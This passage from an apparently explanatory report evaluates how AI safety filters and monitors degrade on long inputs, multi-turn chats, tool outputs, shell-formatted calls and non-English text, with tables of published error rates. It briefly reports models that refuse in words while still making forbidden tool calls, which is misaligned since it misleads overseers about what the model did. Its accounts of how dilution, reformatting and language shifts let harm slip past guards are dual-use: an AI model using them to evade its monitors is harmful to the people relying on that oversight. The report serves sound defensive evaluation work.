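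### Why length hides harm from guard models

She and colleagues doubted that length was the main cause of the flips they saw, since one document caused most of them. But their prompts were fairly short. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guard models on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They placed short harmful or harmless samples inside Wikipedia text, after discarding any text that a guard model had marked as unsafe.

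Across 15 guard model configurations, the average detection rate fell from about 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words. The share of harmless inputs that the guard models correctly cleared fell by only 1.3 points. Much of that drop came from models that answered long inputs in the wrong format, which the researchers counted as errors.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues separated the effects of length and dilution by repeating the harmful sample until it filled the whole input, instead of surrounding it with harmless text. Detection fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points in the matching test with Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmful text making up a smaller share of the input, although length also had some effect.

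In six of the guard models, the harmful sample's share of attention (the weight a model gives each part of its input) fell by a factor of three to five. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when the researchers showed these models only the harmful sample, but fell to 24.0% when they kept an equal amount of random Wikipedia text instead.

The same six guard models also detected less when the surrounding text was not from Wikipedia. Detection fell by 41 points with text from real chatbot conversations, 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text. All these inputs were artificial, though, and harmful content in real long documents may be less isolated.

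One remedy is to split the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one and flag the whole input if any chunk looks harmful. Chen and colleagues added rules that used the input's length to decide whether to split it and how large to make the chunks. The average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 65 to 82 on their main test. The gains were small for guard models that already performed well, and the extra checks required more computation.

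Splitting can also raise the false-positive rate. A 32,768-word input contains 64 chunks of 512 words. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another, it would flag about 6% of such inputs. At 1% per chunk, it would flag 47%.

### Averages and maximums in activation probes

Activation probes face the same tradeoff. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyberattack requests from the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack prompts used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long test prompts, they added code from public repositories to short requests. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

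A probe produces a number for each token and has to combine these numbers into one score. The simplest method is to average them:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless tokens score −1, and the filter flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 1.5, so the filter flags it. If the same 50 tokens appear in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

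An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. Even if each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens in the long prompt have about 5% of the total weight, so the prompt scores −0.7.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because a harmful token's score counts in full however much text surrounds it. But every additional harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. If 1 harmless token in 500,000 happened to score above the threshold, the filter would flag 0.2% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 83% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. (This assumes that tokens are independent, which real ones are not, so the true increase would differ.)

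Kramár and colleagues saw both failures. The table gives their error rates for probes and for Gemini models prompted to do the same job. They trained the probes only on short prompts, except where noted, and chose every probe's threshold using short prompts.

| Filter | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
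| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Maximum probe, 10 maximums | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Maximum probe, 20 maximums | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% |
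| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% |

The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so honest users would have had no false alarms to complain about.

The maximum probes add up the highest value on each of several learned scales. The version with 20 scales flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, which would make it unusable for a coding product. That is an extreme case, since the version with 10 scales flagged 7.76%, and the results of some maximum-based designs varied widely between training runs. But 7.76% is still about 26 times the same version's rate on short harmless prompts.

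### Repairing the probes

The rolling-window probe is a compromise between the two methods. It takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages as its score. Text outside a window cannot dilute a harmful passage inside it, and one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, but it still flagged long harmless prompts at nearly twice the rate of short ones.

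Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. This training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone, because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. A company that retrains its probe for each new main model would pay that cost every time.

When Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, about 8% of prompts went to the language model. The cascade's weighted error was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only on prompts where the probe's score is uncertain. In the worked example, dilution gave the long attack almost the same score as harmless text, so a cascade with an averaging probe would clear it without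 sending it to the language model.

Choosing a new threshold usually repaired the probes in Shire and Kim's study, but it might not be enough for long inputs. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a filter whose scores separated harmful from harmless prompts much less well when inputs were long. The filter compares the main model's internal state at the end of a prompt with those for 100 stored examples, all short. With two main models, its average AUROC on harmful content fell from 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for inputs of more than 1,000. An AUROC of 0.554 is close to chance, so no threshold would give good results.

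Dilution cannot fully explain this fall, because the long prompts in that test contained signs of harm at the beginning, middle and end. Ronchetti also points to a general change in internal states as inputs get longer, which left long prompts far from all the stored examples. Two steps that required no training raised the AUROC. Using a separate set of longer examples for longer inputs raised it to 0.722, and then scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828.

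### Larger models usually cope better

In the Gemini study, the two larger prompted models, Flash and Pro, both missed a slightly smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Pro, the largest of the three, missed more attacks than Flash at both lengths.

Elsewhere, a guard model's size predicts less reliably how well it handles long inputs. The largest model that Chen and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, held up best, with detection falling from 84% to 69% between the shortest and longest inputs. But detection fell from 56% to 7% for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, and from 92% to 50% for the smaller PolyGuard, which has 7 billion.

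Even frontier models can miss more in long inputs. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger asked models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to find subtly dangerous actions in coding agents' transcripts, which often exceed 500,000 tokens. The models missed these actions more often in longer transcripts. This task is probably harder than spotting an explicit request for a cyberattack among files of code, which may be why the Gemini results look better. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short agent sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and that their short-session results did not predict the drop. A company therefore has to test its own filter on inputs as long as those its product will produce.

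### Conversations with many turns

A long conversation is also a long input, but its harm may be spread across messages that each look innocent. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a series of harmless facts about a person that together make that person identifiable. A filter that checks each exchange separately could clear every one. Showing the filter the whole conversation lets it connect the messages but also lengthens its input.

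Training on long documents does not necessarily prepare a filter for conversations. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks but 29.34% of attacks that developed over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. The probes had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from in their training data.

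Flash also flagged 19.67% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 14.09% of harmless single questions about it. This comparison is weak because the test set appears to have contained only 61 of those conversations (the study's error rates for them are all multiples of 1/61).

Synthetic conversations can make a filter look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues found that small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an AUROC of about 1.0 on conversations generated for their benchmark. On a second set, which combined harmful conversations from human testers with harmless ones from real chatbot users, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695.

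They also found a serious flaw in CoSafe, an existing collection of 1,800 conversations. Every harmful conversation had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so counting the user messages gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0. A filter that learned to count messages would pass the test and then flag ordinary customers for asking follow-up questions.

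## What happens when the product gains tools?

Like retrieved documents, tools give a filter new material to read, but much of it isn't prose. If the shop's assistant can look up orders and change delivery addresses, the filter may receive proposed calls, each written as a tool's name with a list of values, such as an order number. It may also receive the results, which could be a record with twenty labelled fields or a two-word confirmation. A coding agent's filter also reads program code, error messages and shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system).

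Programs usually write records in a fixed notation. JSON and YAML, two common notations, put a field name before each value, as in "status: shipped". If a company validated its filter only on prompts, emails and web pages, it hasn't measured the filter's error rate on such records.

Many filters that read tool outputs look for prompt injections. A prompt injection is text placed in material such as an email or product review to make the model follow instructions from someone other than the user.

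### Fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these detectors on two benchmarks that simulate an agent's work. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, and its tools return YAML. τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline, and its tools return JSON.

To measure false positives, Liu needed outputs that were certain to be harmless. Both benchmarks come with a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. The simulated data contained no planted injections, so every output was harmless and needed no human label. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

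To create harmful examples, Liu added published injections to the data, reran the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier search of the outputs for the injected text had missed every copy of one type of injection and labelled those outputs harmless, because AgentDojo splits long text across lines when it writes YAML.

In the table below, a task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one of its harmless outputs. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. The last two columns give the share of injections caught at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate.

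| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
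| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 7.6% | 30.1% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 23.3% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
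| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

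ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. A company that had tested it only on web pages and emails would not have expected the higher rates on tool outputs. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. For example, when an agent changes a password in one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the tool returns a record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard, another detector, gave that record a score of 1.00. Testing on ordinary text can also make a detector look worse than it is on tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but almost no tool outputs.

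Detectors with many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to have many on the other (the rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means the detectors rank in the same order on both). But some rates differed widely. Prismor's was 6.5% on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1's was 31.9% on AgentDojo and 4.8% on τ-bench. So a company that connects new tools should measure its detector's false alarm rate again, even if it has already tested the detector with its old tools.

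Some filters avoided high false-positive rates. Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs and both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs on each benchmark and caught more than half of the injections on each. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses, and Wolf Defender's developers built it for untrusted content that reaches agents. Training on such material may help, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Prompt Guard 2 had few false positives although its documentation mentions no agent data, and Sheltron flagged 10.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs although its documentation does mention agent data. The sample is also small enough that a filter with no false alarms in 339 outputs could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 1%.

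Detection varied even more from one benchmark to another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark made of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included most of the instructions that Liu later injected in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of a tool's output. In τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs in the same form as its training data, and that having seen the same instructions helps little. This is plausible, but Liu could check it for only two of the fifteen detectors, because too little of the others' training data was public.

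### From false alarms to blocked tasks

False alarms add up over the tool outputs in a task, as they do over the chunks of a long document. If the false-positive rate per output is p, a task has n outputs and the errors are independent, then:

share of tasks blocked = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs each. For ProtectAI v2, with p = 30.1%, the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699^3.5) would be blocked. The measured figure was 69.1%.

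The formula is less accurate for some other detectors. It predicts that PIGuard would block 71% of tasks and Prompt Guard 1 would block 74%, but they blocked 59.8% and 53.6%, mainly because false alarms cluster. Prompt Guard 1 raised 108 false alarms in 52 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 raised 102 in 67 tasks. If a task fetches three similar records, a detector may well flag all three, but the task can only fail once. Tasks also differ in length, which lowers the true figure a little, because a long task's extra outputs add less risk than a short task's missing outputs remove. ProtectAI v1's twelve false alarms each occurred in a different task, so it blocked slightly more tasks than the formula predicts (12.4% instead of 11.7%).

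The calculation matters most for long-running agents. With a false-positive rate of 1% per output, the formula gives about 3% of tasks blocked at 3.5 outputs but about 40% at 50 outputs. To block only about 5% of tasks at 50 outputs, the rate per output would have to be about 0.1%. A threshold that suits a chat app may therefore be far too strict for an agent, even if the filter is just as accurate on tool outputs as on chat messages.

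The amount of work lost depends on what the product does after a flag. Liu assumes that the user's task fails when an output is flagged, but in live tests, agents sometimes completed tasks despite flags. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, used a small language model to screen an AgentDojo agent's proposed tool calls. On office tasks, the filter blocked 85% of the calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. None of the attacks on those tasks had succeeded without the filter, so blocking calls had no security benefit there.

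In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to respond when their guard model, TS-Guard, flagged a step by a GPT-4o agent. With injections present, the agent completed 20.8% of AgentDojo's user tasks when a flag ended the task. It completed 42.8% when it received the guard's explanation and could choose another step, compared with 26.9% without a guard. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time with either response. The version that ended tasks also ran Prompt Guard 2, which may explain part of the difference in completed tasks.

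### Markup, field names and declared sources

Liu also found that changing only how the detectors' inputs were written could cause or remove false alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of README files, the documents that introduce software projects. These files were full of tables, badges and links, and when Liu stripped out that markup, PIGuard flagged 5.6%. ProtectAI v2's rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

Field names had a similar effect. On a larger set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% when Liu removed the YAML field names and left only the values. Its detection rate at the default threshold hardly changed, going from 73.1% to 74.3%.

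Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. With the label "other", it flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 85.6% of τ-bench's. With the label "tool_result", those rates fell to 10.6% and 4.4%. A developer who connects a new tool and leaves this one setting at a generic value could cause many more false alarms.

These fixes do little for detection when false alarms must be rare. PIGuard scores some harmless outputs so high that nearly all the injected ones fall below a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. Removing field names lowers many of the harmless scores, but enough stay high to keep the threshold high. At a 1% false-positive rate, removing them raised the share of AgentDojo's injections caught from 2.1% to 3.0% for PIGuard and from 0.5% to 13.2% for ProtectAI v2. Declaring the source reduced Sheltron's detection on AgentDojo at that rate from 30.3% to 20.1%.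 A new threshold can repair a filter whose harmless and harmful scores have shifted together, as in many of Shire and Kim's model updates, but here too many harmless outputs score as high as the injected ones.

Giving a detector more context doesn't necessarily help either. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request along with the tool output, its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the request was probably unfamiliar input too. Two general-purpose language models given both the request and the tool output caught between 54% and 78% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, better than most of the detectors but worse than the best ones. They also require far more computation.

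Liu's absolute figures may not apply to a real product, because both benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and real tools return messier text. Liu also set each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs used to test the detectors, which favours the detectors.

### The same action in a different form

Filters that check proposed calls can also be sensitive to how a call is written. Many agents now write code or shell commands instead of filling in a JSON record for each call. An agent might run the same order lookup through a JSON record or a shell command, and the filter would receive different text in each case.

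*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measured the difference using 1,220 steps from AgentDojo and 718 from AgentHarm, a benchmark where users ask agents to do harmful things. A program rewrote each proposed call as a line of Python and as a shell command, then converted both versions back to confirm that the tool and its values were unchanged. The user's request, the history and the correct label stayed the same. The table gives results on AgentDojo for five guards built for agents and two general-purpose models.

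| Guard | False-positive rate with JSON | Change with Python | Change with shell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 points | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 points | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 points | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 points | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 points | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

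TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless steps when they appeared as shell commands. Its detection rate for harmful steps also rose by 6.6 percentage points, so part of the change resembles the earlier example in which every score rises. But false alarms rose much more, and the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless steps fell from 90.3% to 82.9%. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent already performed poorly before the change, partly because their developers designed them to judge whole plans or completed runs instead of single steps.

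The general-purpose models hardly changed, and neither did StepGuard. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the guard on sets of agent runs that are identical until one decision, when one run takes a harmful action and the others avoid it. They added harmless runs that use the same tools, so the guard could not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. This training may have made it less sensitive to form, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that five guards are too few to identify the cause.

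A parser of about forty lines can fix these rewrites by turning the code or command back into the original record before the guard reads it, which restores the original verdict. But real agents also write loops, pipelines and whole scripts, which often have no equivalent single record, so the parser can't handle them.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 guards on how well they detected risks in sequences of tool calls. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data, but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. Doing well on jailbreak tests is therefore little reason to expect a guard to detect risks in tool calls.

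### Harm in the action instead of the words

A filter can also make the opposite error and miss a harmful action because the text looks ordinary. Guard models such as Llama Guard learn to detect categories of harmful content, including violence and hate. A bank transfer fits none of these categories, but it is harmful if the user didn't ask for it.

Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of 60 tool calls, where it flagged 85% of the policy violations and 9% of the harmless calls. On AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the violations and 10% of the harmless items. Ray concludes that categories of harmful content transfer only partly to the rules an agent must follow.

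Llama Guard did better on the curated set, which contained the tool calls, than on the AgentDojo set, which contained 132 plain-language instructions, so these figures don't show that it is worse at reading tool calls than text. The kind of violation probably matters more than the format. Several of AgentDojo's harmful instructions are hard to tell from a normal request unless the filter's input shows that they came from someone other than the user.

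Another of Ray's tests varied only the source of the instruction. It used 123 pairs of items with the same proposed call and wording. In one item of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorised item it came from a tool's output. A filter that reads only the call must give both items the same score, so it can do no better than chance. When language models also received the context, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised item the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for one with half a billion. The filter therefore needs the context and must be capable enough to use it.

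Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench, a benchmark in which guards judge each proposed step before it runs. In its AgentHarm portion, the user's request is often harmful, so a guard can find the harm in the request. In its AgentDojo portion, the user asks for something ordinary, and the harmful step carries out an injected instruction. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and detection figures.

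| Guard | AgentHarm harmful steps caught | AgentDojo harmful steps caught | AgentDojo harmless steps flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 100.0% | 62.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.6% | 97.2% | 53.8% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 89.5% | 7.4% |

The text moderation models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard missed most of the harmful steps on the AgentDojo benchmark but raised few false alarms, so a company that added tools and kept one of these models as its filter might not notice a problem. GPT-4o and ShieldAgent caught nearly every harmful step but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that a prompt injection anywhere in the agent's history was often enough to make a guard reject the next step, even if the agent had ignored the injection and was doing what the user wanted.

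TS-Guard avoided both errors, but Mou and colleagues had trained it on similar steps, all written in JSON. Its false-positive rate rose from 8% to 29% with shell commands. Zheng and colleagues report 95.7% accuracy for StepGuard on the AgentDojo steps, compared with 91.7% for TS-Guard.

### Models that refuse in words but still act

A filter that reads only text can miss a forbidden tool call when the main model's reply is a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools in settings such as finance, law and drug research, then asked them for things that each setting's rules forbade. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call but then refused the request in its final message. An output filter that read only the final message would have seen the refusal but not the call.

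Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they refused a request while also making the forbidden tool call 219 times in about 4,500 runs, and every model did so at least once. The rate depended heavily on the model and the prompt. When the prompt urged the models to use their tools, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

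Cartagena and Teixeira tested models, not filters. Most of their requests used jailbreaks, so the figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Their scoring rules also counted 3.8% of runs with permitted requests as violations. They did test one protection, a set of fixed rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool outputs. With neutral prompts, these fixed rules reduced the share of runs that exposed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the rules.

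*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) found much less of this mismatch. Unsafe calls were still common, at 10.6% of 1,600 runs without a filter, but only one of those runs also included a refusal in text. The two studies used different scenarios and had only one model in common, GPT-5.2.

Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, also compared a filter that read the model's text with one that read the proposed call. On average, reading the call gave no clear advantage in this study. The text filter reduced unsafe calls to 8.1% of runs and the call filter to 7.7%, a difference well within chance. Their false-positive rates were 2.0% and 2.2%.

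The results behind these averages differed by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text filter reduced unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the call filter reduced them only to 6.8%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the call filter reduced them from 9.6% to 5.6%, and the text filter only to 8.8%. Verma and colleagues suggest that Claude usually makes no call when it refuses in text, so a text filter works unusually well with it. If that is right, a company that relies on a text filter could lose much of its protection by switching to another main model, even if the tools and the filter stay the same.

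## What happens when the product opens to new languages?

Suppose the shop opens its assistant to customers in India, who ask about late orders in Hindi. The tools, help pages and kinds of question stay the same, but the filter now reads words and letters that may have been rare in its training data. It may block more harmless questions than it did in English, miss more harm, or both.

The main model's training to refuse harmful requests may also work less well in the new language. Researchers often call both this training and the filter "guardrails", but they use different training data, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. A filter could miss a harmful request in Swahili that the main model then refuses, or block a harmless one that the main model would have answered well.

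### Why errors differ by language

A filter trained on few harmful examples in a language may miss harm in that language. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the harmful prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, and 29% of those in RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. On both, about 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, so its main error was missing harm. Language may not explain all of the misses, because PolyGuardPrompts includes English and RTP-LX contains insults that don't ask the model for anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its guard model of the same name, excludes RTP-LX because of those insults.

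Some filters perform almost as well in other languages as in English. According to *Exstill* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 89.9 on English prompts and 88.3 on prompts in five other languages.

Word-splitting can also cause errors. A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has whole words for common languages but only fragments for many others. A filter may miss a dangerous word that has been split into fragments, or mistake an unfamiliar string of fragments for the scrambled text of a disguised attack. Splitting words into fragments also makes inputs longer. At five tokens per word, a 300-word message has 1,500 tokens, more than the 1,200-token maximum in HaloGuard's training.

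Many bilingual people also mix languages. A customer might ask "where is my order?" by typing "mera order kahan hai?", which is Hindi in Latin letters with one English word. Astroware told its translators to write Hindi only in its own script, and *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that the training data only partly covers mixed-language prompts.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested several filters on attack prompts that mix languages. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 77 and the smaller DuoGuard scored 53, while both versions of their own filter scored above 92. These scores mostly reflect how much harm the filters missed, and don't show whether a filter would block the customer with the late order.

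### The script shortcut

Astroware's first attempt at a multilingual filter instead flagged harmless text, because the company had translated only its harmful training examples. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

To remove this shortcut, Astroware translated each harmful prompt and a harmless prompt on the same topic into 46 languages. This made script alone a much weaker predictor of the label. The company also had to limit how much translated text it added. In an earlier mix, harmless translations had grown to about two-thirds of the data, and the filter caught less harm in English.

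The table gives error rates for the two sizes of the finished filter.

| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | False negatives, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | False negatives, 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
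| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Average over languages | 23.9% | 1.9% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

The averages are correct only if the Indic and Southeast Asian rows each cover one language. In PolyGuardPrompts, those would be Hindi and Thai.

In the *HaloGuard 1.0* table, English has a false-positive rate of 22.1%, almost the same as Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. Non-Latin script alone therefore no longer seems to raise the rate much, and the remaining problem is mainly in Hindi and Thai. The paper concludes that the fix was only partial, because every group's rate is far above an English rate of 4.3%, but that English rate comes from other benchmarks.

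Astroware attributes the high false-positive rates to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. However, the other three groups had even smaller shares, at 25% to 28%, and much lower false-positive rates, so the cause is still unclear. A filter five times larger helped only a little and missed more harm in both languages.

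### From 13 training languages to 100

Few companies can collect safety data in every language their customers use, so Bansal and Mishra trained a filter, CREST, on 13 languages and tried to cover 100 by relying on similarities between languages.

Bansal and Mishra started with XLM-R, a model that had learned from ordinary text in 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts in each language. An algorithm then sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They chose one or two languages with plentiful data from each group, translated an English safety dataset into them, and trained the filter on the result.

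Bansal and Mishra published separate scores for 11 languages with little data, none of which the filter was trained on. The smaller version averaged an F1 score of 83.7 in English and did worst in Thai (77.7), Icelandic (78.5) and Hausa (79.1). The larger version scored 86.3 in English and did worst in Icelandic (82.6), Pashto (83.7) and Hausa (83.9). They attribute the Icelandic result to how the filter splits words, because Icelandic words have many different endings.

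Training a filter on a related language can work nearly as well as training it on the target language. In Sindhi, a filter trained only on Hindi scored 86.1, slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi, which scored 85.6. In Assamese, the Hindi filter scored 83.9 and a filter trained on Assamese scored 84.7. Relatedness matters, since a filter trained on Chinese averaged 82.7 across six Indic languages, compared with 86.3 for one trained on Hindi.

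F1 scores can hide an increase in false alarms. The smaller version of CREST scored higher on average in Javanese than in English (85.7 compared with 83.7). Much of that lead came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a filter that flags more of everything does better. On the Aegis benchmark, which mixes safe and unsafe items, the filter scored 80.2 in Javanese and 84.2 in English. It may therefore flag Javanese text more readily, but F1 scores are not enough to confirm this. Most of the 100 languages have no published score, so a vendor's list of supported languages does not show that a filter is equally accurate in all of them.

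### Translated tests

Most of these scores come from English test items that were translated, usually by machine. Translation doesn't change how the filter treats real users, but it can make the measured error rates wrong. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation and the filter clears it, the test counts a miss even though the filter was right. Translation is also likely to hide some real errors. Astroware found that translation models tend to turn slang and terse messages into clean, formal prose, so a filter may do better on the translations than on what people type.

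Local rules can also change the correct label, which is called concept shift. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write test items directly in 13 language settings, with French and Canadian French counted separately, following rules from 17 regional regulatory sources. They kept only the items that at least four of five language models labelled the same way. In a sample, human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average, so test items written directly in each language still need careful review.

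CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culturally specific material that was not machine-translated. The larger version's F1 score there was 56.8, about 30 points below its English average. The topics also differed from those in the English tests, so translation is only one possible reason for the lower score.

### When the main model refuses

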